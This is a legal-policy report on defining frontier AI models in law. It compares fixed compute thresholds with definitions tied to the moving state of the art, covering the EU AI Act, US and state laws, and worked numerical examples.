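# Regulating AI through a definition tied to the moving state of the art

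## What it means to tie a legal rule to the state of the art

Some laws define a requirement by reference to the best technology or knowledge of the day instead of a fixed number or a named technique. European data protection law, for example, obliges companies to take the "state of the art" into account when they secure personal data. Security that satisfied the law when it passed in 2016 may fall short today, even if the wording is the same. State of the art means, broadly, the most advanced technology, practice or knowledge at a given date. The phrase appears throughout European legislation but has no standard legal definition, as Schmitz observes in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of ‘State of the Art’*. Patent law, product liability law and environmental law each have their own version. Legislators who want to regulate advanced AI now have to decide whether they can use the same approach.

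Suppose a legislator wants to put duties on only the few most capable general-purpose models, which the industry calls frontier models. The models that fit this description keep changing. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way, listed seven on 15 May 2026: GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, Muse Spark from Meta, Grok 4.3 from xAI, Mistral Large 3 from Mistral and DeepSeek V4 from DeepSeek. By December, newer models had overtaken the list. A bill that named those seven in May could easily have missed the models its sponsors cared about most by the time it came to a vote.

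### Compute and benchmarks

Legislators have mostly used a measurement, training compute, instead of naming models. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts those numbers as the model processes data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format computers use for decimals.

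Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a processor built for AI work that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. To reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's and New York's AI safety laws, a developer would need roughly 530,000 of those processors for a week, or about 10,000 for a year, and more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. The EU AI Act's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Computing costs rise roughly in proportion to the amount of compute, so reaching the higher threshold costs about ten times as much.

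When Heim and Koessler wrote, training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, it grows tenfold every twenty months.

Compute is a measure of the calculation used to train a model, while a benchmark tests the model's capability on a fixed set of questions or tasks, scored the same way for every model so that results are comparable. Capability is closer to what legislators worry about, but it is harder to measure, and nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Heim and Koessler therefore prefer compute as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider, such as the company renting out the processors, can check it. They concede that it is an imperfect proxy for risk. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, and refinements after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five-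 to twentyfold increase in compute would. Two models trained with the same amount of compute may therefore differ greatly in capability.

### Three ways for a rule to follow technology

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold. The legislature writes a number into a statute, such as 10^26 operations, and it stays the same until the legislature amends it. Anyone can see what the threshold is, but it starts going out of date as soon as the statute passes.

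A legislature can also let an authority revise the number, as the EU AI Act does. How much this helps depends on how fast the authority can act. US agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and take comments before it takes effect. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) cites agencies' estimates that the whole process takes between six months and more than four years, with an average of 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, it would increase about 128-fold in 3.5 years. The process can be faster, though, because Congress can prescribe a quicker procedure and agencies can skip steps for good cause. For decades, one agency issued weekly rules on the volume of farm produce because, it argued, nobody could predict markets and weather a month ahead. Van Arsdale and Frazier cite a 1992 federal appeals court case on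 the practice.

Each revision of a compute threshold reopens a policy question, because someone has to decide which way to move it and the considerations conflict. Heim and Koessler point out that improving algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since developers can reach dangerous capabilities with less compute. But the same improvements, together with cheaper computing, bring smaller companies over the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Any evidence that the models just above the threshold are harmless is another reason to raise it.

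The remaining option is a relative definition, which covers a model according to how close it is to the most advanced one. It might cover, for instance, every model that took at least a tenth as much compute to train as the largest did. When a developer trains a new largest model, the threshold rises without a vote or a rulemaking. In *Der Stand der Technik im Schweizer Umweltrecht*, a legal opinion for the Swiss environment office, Heselhaus (2023) explains that a statute or ordinance reflects the technology of its time until the next amendment, whereas a clause that refers to the state of the art moves continuously. He found such clauses in all four legal systems he compared (the EU, Germany, Austria and Switzerland). In all four, they created some uncertainty about where the technology stands at any moment, which officials regularly have to resolve when they grant permits.

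Some arrangements fall in between. American food and drug law defines "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a published standard, and automatically adopts its future editions. (A federal regulation, unlike a statute, must name a particular version, according to Van Arsdale and Frazier.) Congress need not act again for the definition to change, but it can change only as fast as the body responsible for the standard revises it.

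### Four jobs for a moving reference

Laws have long referred to the state of the art, and supporters of a relative definition can point to them, but these laws use the phrase for different purposes.

Laws most often use the phrase "state of the art" in conduct rules, which decide what a regulated party must do. Operators of critical infrastructure in Germany, for example, must take the state of the art into account when protecting their computer systems. BSI, the federal cybersecurity agency, explains that the phrase has proved more useful than concrete technical requirements because technology develops faster than legislation. An electricity supplier that falls somewhat behind on encryption still knows that the law applies to it, and an inspector can tell it to upgrade. A scope rule, which decides who is regulated, leaves no such room for correction. An AI developer that misjudges its distance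 from the frontier may not realize that it is regulated, and may skip a notification that was due before the model existed. The phrase's success in conduct rules is therefore weak evidence that it would work in scope rules.

A good scope rule will not necessarily produce good conduct. A law could cover exactly the seven models on Sexton's list and require their developers to use state-of-the-art safeguards, yet achieve very little if those companies had not yet worked out what good safeguards were. *Stand der Technik und Verhältnismäßigkeit*, a University of Wuppertal text on workplace safety, treats the state of the art as a relative level of protection, determined by comparing the solutions companies already use. When there are few companies and the problems are new, there are few solutions to compare.

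In product liability, the state of the art works as a defence. Under the EU directive of 1985, a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time it put the product into circulation could not have revealed the defect. The court looks back at a fixed date. With expert witnesses and plenty of time, judges in 2035 may well be able to reconstruct what toxicologists knew about an ingredient in 2026. This later reconstruction doesn't help a company that has to choose its safety measures in 2026 under a conduct rule.

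Patent law uses the state of the art to set the bar for a reward. An invention can be patented only if it is new and not obvious given what was already public, so a chemist who has doubled the life of a battery will gladly give the patent office the data that prove it. A scope rule creates the opposite incentive. An AI developer just below a regulatory line has a reason to withhold its best benchmark result, because being ahead brings duties.

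### The Kalkar decision

The German Federal Constitutional Court gave the fullest judicial defence of open-ended references to technology in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), a dispute over a nuclear reactor. Section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant took every precaution against damage that was necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. In December 1972 the authorities granted a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder, a type of reactor that produces and recycles plutonium, at Kalkar. A farmer who lived within a mile of the site sued. The higher administrative court in Münster considered section 7 unconstitutional so far as it allowed fast breeders. According to the abstract of its 1977 ruling, *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act*, the grounds were separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule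 of law. On this view, Parliament should have set more concrete criteria itself.

The Constitutional Court disagreed, and in doing so it set out three tiers of reference that German lawyers still use.

The generally recognised rules of technology are the least demanding. An agency or court only has to find out what most practitioners think. A technique must have proved itself in use, but it need not be the best available, and Schmitz adds that published industrial standards are presumed to qualify. The weakness, as the court saw, is that majority opinion lags behind developing technology. Published standards can lag too, according to a 1998 judgment cited in *Standardization and the state of the art* by KAN, the German commission on workplace safety and standards.

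The middle tier, the state of the art, drops the requirement of general recognition. Marburger (1981), in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, describes it as the set of especially effective safety solutions that draw on the newest findings. These solutions need not be widely used in industry, but experiments must have made it reasonably certain that they are suitable for practical use. This standard gives better protection, but agencies and courts have more trouble establishing the facts because they can no longer just check whether most practitioners accept a solution.

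The strictest tier is the state of science and technology, which the Atomic Energy Act uses. Schmitz writes that it requires the precautions that the latest scientific knowledge calls for, whether or not they are technically feasible and available. A plant therefore cannot go ahead until engineers can build the necessary safeguards. Officials must consider findings from outside the prevailing scientific view as well as the view itself. Marburger limits this to hypotheses that have survived experimental testing, since the strictest tier would otherwise be the most prone to error.

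A single technique can pass through all three. A new encryption method, for example, starts as a research result, becomes state of the art around the time someone brings it to market, and ends up as common practice.

The Federal Constitutional Court accepted so open a formula partly because Parliament had made the basic choice, to permit nuclear power, in a formal statute. How precise the constitution requires a law to be depends on the subject, and the court thought a rigid standard for reactor safety, if anyone could write one, would hold back both technical development and protection. The open wording gave what it called "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". In its view, some legal uncertainty was tolerable where the alternative was an impractical rule or none at all, and the executive was better placed than the legislature to keep adjusting safety measures. The court acknowledged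 that this shifted the difficulty to agencies, and to judges when cases reach them, who have to supply the content that the legislature left out.

Marburger reports critics' complaint that the open terms overburdened agencies and courts and deprived investors in large projects of the certainty they needed, and he thought it a serious one. He also doubted that the strictest tier required precautions up to the limits of human knowledge regardless of cost, as the judgment seemed to imply. Engineers can nearly always make a plant a little safer by spending more, so such a duty would have no end. In his view, except in cases of clear danger, the duty stops where the remaining probability of harm is low enough and the cost of further measures would be out of all proportion to the gain.

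The decision is a weaker precedent for AI than it may look, because the open-ended part of section 7 was a conduct rule. The fast breeder at Kalkar was clearly a nuclear installation, and a licensing authority settled what the state of science required before the operator was allowed to build. A relative definition of frontier AI would make it uncertain who is covered, possibly with no licensing authority to ask. The tiers do carry over as a choice of reference point: what most developers can do, what the best model on the market can do, or what the best model in a laboratory can do. This choice already matters. When Sexton wrote, Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting their latest models to selected organisations because of the models' skill at cyberattack and defence, and a legislature would have to decide whether such a model counts towards the state of the art used to judge other developers'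 models.

### Application, gaming and drift

Whether a relative definition can work for AI depends on three questions. The first, application, is whether regulators and developers can find out, when they need to know, whether a given model falls under the rule. The second, gaming, is whether a company can escape the rule by changing what it reports, releases or builds while still doing what the legislature wanted to regulate. The third, drift, is whether, once the frontier has moved, the definition still covers the models that led the legislature to act.

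The scope of a fixed threshold also changes over time, as more models cross it. Sexton, citing the research group Epoch AI, reports that at least 30 models had crossed the EU's 10^25 threshold by June 2025 and that 357 are projected to have done so by 2030. Few of those would be at the frontier. A relative definition would keep the group small, but it can exclude models that are still dangerous. A model that was dangerous enough to regulate in May may drop out of scope by December because better ones have appeared, even though it is as capable as before.

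## How AI laws define the most advanced models

The main relative definition in force is in the EU's AI Act. The Act puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", such as testing the models for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents. These rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The definition contains no number, so the threshold should rise whenever a developer releases a more advanced model.

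In practice, the EU identifies the most advanced models mainly by training compute. Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold is fixed, while the Act's definition moves with the state of the art, so the two no longer cover the same models.

### Reading Article 3(64) closely

The word "recorded" in Article 3(64) implies that somebody has tested the most advanced models and written down the results, but the article does not specify who. Developers publish scores for their own models, using test settings they choose. Independent testers also publish scores, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, could run its own tests. Results for the same model may well differ depending on who tested it.

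Unreleased models probably do not count towards the reference point. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. If a laboratory has something much better in-house than anything it sells, the standard for everyone else stays where the best released model put it. (A company that uses an unreleased model to run parts of its business might have gone beyond "research", in which case the answer is less clear.)

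The definition in Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act does not specify a date for "most advanced". The better reading is the most advanced at the time of the assessment. Fixing the standard at 2024, when the Act passed, would make GPT-4 and its contemporaries the reference point, and almost every large new model would match them. It would also fit poorly with Article 51(3), which requires the Commission to adjust the compute threshold to reflect "the state of the art". Even if the standard moves, Article 3(64) does not settle whether a model leaves the class once better ones have overtaken it.

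"Match" is the hardest word to interpret. Suppose the three best models score 90, 88 and 85 per cent on a test of 500 questions. Chance alone typically moves each score by about one and a half points, so the first two models are hard to tell apart, while the third is probably a little weaker. On a strict reading, only the first model sets the standard, and the second matches it within the error of the test. A more generous reading puts all three in the reference group, because the article refers to the most advanced models in the plural. The third model is then covered because it helps to define the frontier. Somebody has to decide how many models belong in that group before anyone can judge whether a fourth matches them, and the Act gives no margin for making that decision.

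It is also unclear how many capabilities a model has to match. One model may lead in programming but trail in biology. If a model had to equal the best result in every field, there might be no model that qualifies, but if one field were enough, a fairly ordinary model with a single strength would qualify.

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes a way to compare models' overall capabilities. The study was written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre but does not represent the Commission's position. The method starts from the scores of many models on a diverse set of existing benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and a statistical technique called principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of scores that captures most of the differences between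 models. Each model then gets a position on one scale, or a very small number of scales, instead of dozens of separate results. If a model is strong in one field and weak in another, its single strength raises the combined score only a little. The scale can show that one model is slightly behind another, but whether that is close enough to count as a match is a legal choice.

### The presumption of 10^25 operations

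Pairing a definition like this with a compute threshold is useful because developers plan a model's compute before they may know its full capabilities. According to Recital 111, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles of the EU law, people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better once it is on the market. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, under the recitals, developers are expected to know before they finish a model that it will pass the threshold, because they have to allocate the computing power in advance. A developer has to notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It could hardly give this early notice using Article 3(64) alone, because there would not yet be a model to compare with its rivals.

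When negotiators were settling the Act in late 2023, the 10^25 threshold and the definition covered nearly the same models. *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, a research note by Bas from that period, reproduced Epoch AI's list of the largest models by training compute. Only GPT-4 was above 10^25, at about 2.1 × 10^25. Google's PaLM 2 came next at 7.3 × 10^24. The threshold was then a reasonable way to turn "the most advanced models" into something a developer could calculate.

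Dozens of models are now above the EU AI Act's threshold, but a literal reading of Article 3(64) would cover only a handful of them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the threshold as sufficient but not necessary for classification. That accurately describes how the presumption for models above the threshold operates, although a developer can try to rebut the presumption. *Legal Considerations* also concludes that the EU's class is probably much broader than the one in the American executive order of 2023.

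Article 52 allows a developer whose model is above the threshold to argue that it "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. The Commission's guidelines add that the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. In principle, this brings back the relative definition, because a company can remove its model from the systemic-risk category by showing that it is clearly weaker than the best models.

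The word "exceptionally" in Article 52 suggests that the drafters expected nearly every model above 10^25 to belong in the class, which was reasonable when there was only one such model. If most models above the threshold are now well behind the frontier, most of their developers have some basis for a rebuttal, and such cases are no longer exceptional. The Commission could read the article generously and spend a lot of time comparing mid-ranking models with the leaders, or read it strictly and keep models in the class that do not meet its definition. It could avoid this choice by raising the threshold.

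The Act can also apply to a model below the threshold. Article 51(1) covers any model that has high-impact capabilities, however little compute it took to train. The Commission may also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII lists seven criteria the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used for training, the kinds of input and output the model handles, benchmark results, and the number of users.

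The last of these makes designation depend on more than a model's distance from the frontier. A cheap model that is two years behind but has hundreds of millions of European users could qualify because of its reach, which is a reason for concern in its own right under recital 111. A purely relative definition would not cover that model.

### The power to amend, so far unused

Article 51(3) is meant to keep the numerical thresholds in line with the definition. It requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, in response to developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". Pinsent Masons reads this as a statutory duty, but the Commission has considerable discretion because it judges when a change has become necessary.

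Requests for a change began before the obligations applied. In January 2025 the French government asked the Commission to update the threshold, criteria and indicators by 2 August that year, as Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*. In July, independent experts who had helped to draft the EU's code of practice for these models called for a higher threshold, according to *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) by MLex, a regulatory news service. The following month MLex reported that France and Germany were pushing to raise the threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September.

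The Commission then put a review on its list of priorities for 2026 and moved work on the systemic-risk criteria down the list, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold. The official text on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, current to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25, although the EU had by then amended other parts of the Act through the Digital Omnibus package.

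Eighteen months after the French request, the number had not changed. At the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler found, the largest training runs would have grown about eightfold in that time. Updating the number did not require a new statute, and governments and experts were asking for roughly the same change.

In 2023, Bas proposed a different definition, covering models with "a wide range of high capabilities" resulting from resource-intensive training. It left every threshold and benchmark to the Commission, so the Act itself would contain no number. He suggested a starting threshold of 10^24, which would have caught about ten models from seven organisations. This might not have kept the threshold up to date, since the Commission already has the power to change the number in the Act and has not done so. The main difference is that the Act as passed keeps a number from 2023 if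 the Commission does nothing, whereas Bas's wording would have provided no usable definition until the Commission acted.

### The American thresholds

The figure of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order contained two definitions of a "dual-use foundation model". The first covered models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One example was making it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon. A model could meet this definition regardless of how much compute was used to train it or how it compared with other models.

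The second definition temporarily determined who had to report to the government. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. The order required the Department of Commerce to replace these figures with its own technical conditions and update them regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The first released model to pass 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, as the think tank Center for Data Innovation notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. No released model had met the 10^26 threshold when the order ended, so the threshold was a forecast about future models. American states have since copied it.

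California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, wrote the forecast into statute. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law can therefore cover a company as soon as it starts a training run, which would be impossible if the definition depended on test results.

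Most of the obligations in SB 53 apply to "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, as Latham & Watkins explain in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. This condition exempts small companies and universities from these obligations, but also any well-funded laboratory that has trained an exceptionally capable model and not yet sold anything. California's Department of Technology must assess the law every year and recommend whether to update its definitions, but only the legislature can change them. This arrangement is weaker than the one in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The final version of that bill would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027.

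New York's RAISE Act originally combined a similar compute threshold with a requirement that a model had cost at least $100 million in compute. It also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the output of a larger one. In March 2026 the legislature removed both provisions and adopted California's language. Removing the cost floor keeps models covered as computing gets cheaper, but removing the distillation clause means that a small model that gained much of a frontier model's ability through distillation can fall outside the law, because its own training took so little compute.

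Illinois followed with SB 315, which also uses the California definition. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) confirms that all three laws have been enacted. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives, would put the same threshold into federal law.

Copying the threshold lets a developer work out its position in every state from a single calculation. But if 10^26 is the wrong number, it is wrong in every state that copied it, and each legislature has to correct it separately. The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for the number. It wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and revise it regularly. The European record suggests that simply telling an agency to keep a definition current may not be enough.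 Congress would probably also need to set a deadline for revisions, or a rule for what happens if the agency doesn't make them.

### California's proposal to lower the threshold

On 7 December 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, introduced AB 1, a bill that would strengthen SB 53 and place independent evaluators inside the largest developers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that the bill lowers the compute threshold to 10^25. The summary from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), does not give a compute figure, so for now the number depends on Mowshowitz's account. Under a new test described in the summary, a developer would count as large if it spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, which would cover well-funded laboratories that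 have nothing to sell.

If Mowshowitz is right about the number, California is considering lowering its threshold to 10^25, while France and Germany want the EU to raise its threshold from that level. Heim and Koessler described these two conflicting pressures. France and Germany are looking at how many companies now exceed the threshold, while a lower Californian figure would allow for better algorithms. Bas cites an estimate that algorithmic improvements halve the compute needed for a given level of performance in language modelling every 5 to 13 months. Over the roughly three years since Biden's order, that is a reduction of between sevenfold and more than a hundredfold. If the aim is to keep covering the level of capability that 10^26 represented in 2023, a tenfold cut in the threshold would be near the low end of that range.

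Legislators who lower a compute threshold are usually worried about what a model can do, regardless of how many other models can do the same. A relative definition would not address that worry, because it would exempt models that had reached 2023-level capabilities with less compute.

The bill is at an early stage. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. SB 27, introduced on the same day as this bill, would limit how much of their computing power frontier developers may use to develop AI that improves itself. These limits are a rule about developers' conduct, and Mowshowitz says the government could change them over time.

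### Relative wording elsewhere

For the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the UK government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The EU's wording in Article 3(64) is almost the same, but "today's" makes the problem with dates more obvious, because a reader in 2026 has to decide whether it refers to the day of the summit or the day of reading. This hardly mattered in 2023, because the definition served to set the agenda of a meeting and no company had duties that depended on it. Its usefulness for choosing what ministers should discuss doesn't show that it can be used to decide who must notify a regulator.

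The United States briefly adopted a relative rule. In January 2025 the Department of Commerce issued the AI Diffusion rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and of model weights, the parameters needed to run a model. The rule set a threshold of 10^26 operations for weights but exempted any closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) that was less powerful than the best open-weight model, which anyone can download. As open models improved, the exemption would have covered more powerful closed models without a new rule. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, before most companies had to comply, so it never became clear how officials would have compared the models.

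The export rule measured models against the best open model, and this reference point followed from the rule's purpose. Controlling the export of a secret model achieves little if a foreign buyer can download a better one for free, even if the free one is not the most advanced in the world. It is harder to say why a model's distance from the most advanced model should matter for the duties in the AI Act. A model does not become safer to release because a competitor has released a stronger one, except to the extent that the stronger model has already made the same harm possible.

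South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves its compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations. The government can therefore change the threshold without going back to the legislature, which is easier than amending the American state laws, but the threshold stays fixed until the government changes it.

| Law or text | Measure | Fixed or relative | Who may move the line |
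|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(64) | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models | Relative | Moves with new models; the Commission can also designate models |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | More than 10^25 FLOP, open to rebuttal | Fixed | Commission, by delegated act |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological data | Fixed | Department of Commerce |
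| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; strictest duties above $500 million revenue | Fixed | Legislature, after a yearly assessment |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | California's definition | Fixed | Legislature |
| Illinois SB 315 | California's definition | Fixed | Legislature |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | More than 10^26 operations | Fixed | Congress, if it passes |
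| California AB 1 (bill) | Reportedly 10^25 operations; strictest duties above $100 million a year in frontier research spending | Fixed | Legislature, if it passes |
| UK summit definition, 2023 | Capabilities that match or exceed those of "today's" most advanced models | Relative | No legal force |
| US AI Diffusion rule (rescinded 2025) | 10^26 operations, with an exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one | Fixed, with a relative exemption | Department of Commerce; the exemption moves with open models |
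| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 operations | Fixed | Government, by presidential decree |

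## How a relative threshold works, with numbers

Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act covers models that match the most advanced ones, but it gives no margin for deciding what counts as a match. The simplest way to supply a margin is a fraction. The drafter picks a measure, such as training compute, and a number k between 0 and 1. The rule then covers a model at time t if

s ≥ k × M(t)

where s is the model's score on that measure and M(t) is the highest score of any model at that time. If k is 0.1, the rule covers every model with at least a tenth of the leader's score. For compute, that means every model within one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of the largest.

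In an invented market with five models in year 1, model A took 6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, B took 2 × 10^26, C took 8 × 10^25, D took 3 × 10^25 and E took 5 × 10^24. With k = 0.1, the threshold is a tenth of A's compute, or 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the rule covers A, B and C.

Two more models, F and G, come out in year 2. G took 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which makes it the new leader and moves the threshold to 4 × 10^26. A is still above the threshold, but B and C now fall below it, although neither has changed.

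F took only 7 × 10^25 FLOP to train, but it is as capable as G because its developer found a better training method. The rule does not cover F. If F had come out a year earlier, when the threshold was 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the rule would have covered it.

F needed 57 times less compute than G. That is a large gap, but MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from a research institute concerned with AI risk, makes it believable. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, against about threefold in an older estimate. At 60-fold a year, a developer could match G on F's budget about a year after G appeared. At 16-fold it would take about a year and a half, and at threefold more than three and a half years. F arrives sooner than any of these rates would allow, but the largest model may also be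 an inefficient one. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining behind it than any earlier model, yet was not markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training.)

Fixed thresholds give different results in the same market. A threshold of 10^25 covers A, B, C and D in year 1 and everything except E in year 2. That includes F, but also D, which has less than 1 per cent of G's compute. A threshold of 10^26 covers A and B in year 1 and adds G in year 2, but does not cover F.

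### Choices for the drafter

The right value of k depends on the measure. A tenth of the leader's compute is a meaningful quantity because compute has a true zero, but index scores often lack one. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra, the leader in September 2026, 166 points on an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, Gemini 3 Pro had about 154 in November 2025, or 93 per cent of the leader's score ten months later. With k = 0.1, hardly any model would ever fall outside a rule based on this index, so a margin in points would make more sense.

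For compute, the number of models covered grows more slowly than k falls. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many new models a year would come within various distances of the largest one. Their median forecasts for 2025 to 2028 are 6 to 8 models a year within half an order of magnitude (k of about 0.32) and 20 to 24 within one and a half (k of about 0.03). On these forecasts, cutting k tenfold roughly triples the number of models. In the invented market, k = 0.01 would put the year 2 threshold at 4 × 10^25, which catches F and brings B and C back in.

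The drafter also has to specify which models can set M(t). Because M(t) is a maximum, a single unusual model can move the threshold for everyone. Kumar and Manning left out the AlphaGo family, which plays the board game Go, as outliers when they identified the largest model of each past year. A statute would need its own rule for excluding outliers. Limiting the comparison to general-purpose models would rule out AlphaGo, but not a very large and inefficient chatbot. One remedy is to measure against the second-largest model. In year 2 that is A, so the threshold stays at 6 × 10^25 and F falls under the rule. The result is the same if G is unreleased and the statute counts only released models.

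A relative threshold also depends on when the regulator compares models, which could be continuously, once at release, or at set intervals. Kumar and Manning sketch a version in which the regulator looks up the largest existing model at the start of a three-month period. Any model trained during those three months would face extra reporting duties if it came within one order of magnitude of that model or exceeded it. Developers would know the threshold in advance, but only shortly before it applied. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes that the largest training runs last about 100 days, so one threshold could apply when a run starts and another when it finishes.

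A developer that plans around today's threshold can at least be wrong in only one direction. As long as M(t) never falls, the threshold never falls either. The developer may prepare for duties that no longer apply by the time it releases the model, but a model that is too small today won't come into scope later unless its developer trains it further. (A downward correction to the leader's compute figure would be an exception.)

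The last choice is whether coverage can lapse. If the regulator applies the formula afresh each year, B is no longer covered in year 2. If a model's status is fixed at release, B and C stay covered until their developers retire them. This protects against old models that are still dangerous, but the list of covered models grows every year, which is the problem a relative threshold was supposed to solve.

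### Ranks, percentiles and lags

A statute could cover the n highest-ranked models instead of those that reach a fraction of the leader's score. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defined frontier models as those in the top 10 by training compute when they were released. The current version uses the top 5. This change matters little in a research database, but in a statute it would end coverage for a company whose model ranked seventh.

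A threshold based on rank gives the regulator a predictable workload, because there are always exactly n models to supervise if models lose coverage when they drop out of the top n. But it doesn't account for how far apart the models are in compute. The top three in year 2 are G, A and B, even though B has only 5 per cent of G's compute. A top-five rule in year 1 would cover E, which has less than 1 per cent of A's compute.

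A percentile rule, such as one covering the top tenth of all models, depends on how many small models are on the list. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train, and it classed 156 of them as notable. The rule would cover about 32 models if it used the full list, twice as many as if it used only the notable ones. Adding small models to the list would also expand the regulated group, with every ten bringing in one more large model.

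With a lagged reference, the regulator compares today's models with the leading model from an earlier date, such as a year ago. The year 2 threshold is then 6 × 10^25, a tenth of A's compute, and the rule covers A, B, C, F and G. Developers know the threshold a year ahead, but more models come into scope. If leading compute grows fivefold a year, k = 0.1 with a one-year lag has the same effect as k = 0.02 without one. A drafter who wants to give notice without covering the extra models can raise k to 0.5.

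| Rule | Covered in year 1 | Covered in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 10^25 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D, F, G |
| Fixed threshold of 10^26 | A, B | A, B, G |
| A tenth of the leader, coverage can lapse | A, B, C | A, G |
| A tenth of the leader, status fixed at release | A, B, C | A, B, C, G |
| Top three models | A, B, C | A, B, G |
| Top 40 per cent, rounded down | A, B | A, G |
| A tenth of the previous year's leader | Depends on the year before | A, B, C, F, G |

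None of the rules that catch F do so because of its capability. They catch it because their thresholds happen to be low enough.

### How long a model stays in scope

Suppose the leader's compute grows by a factor r every year. A model that leads today with compute s will face a leader with s × r^t after t years. It drops out when k × r^t passes 1, which happens at

t = ln(1/k) / ln(r)

With k = 0.1, t is about 20 months if growth is fourfold a year, which is Heim and Koessler's figure, and about 17 months if it is fivefold. Epoch AI estimates that growth for frontier language models since 2020 has been about fivefold a year, with a 90 per cent interval from fourfold to sixfold. Sixfold growth would shorten t to about 15 months.

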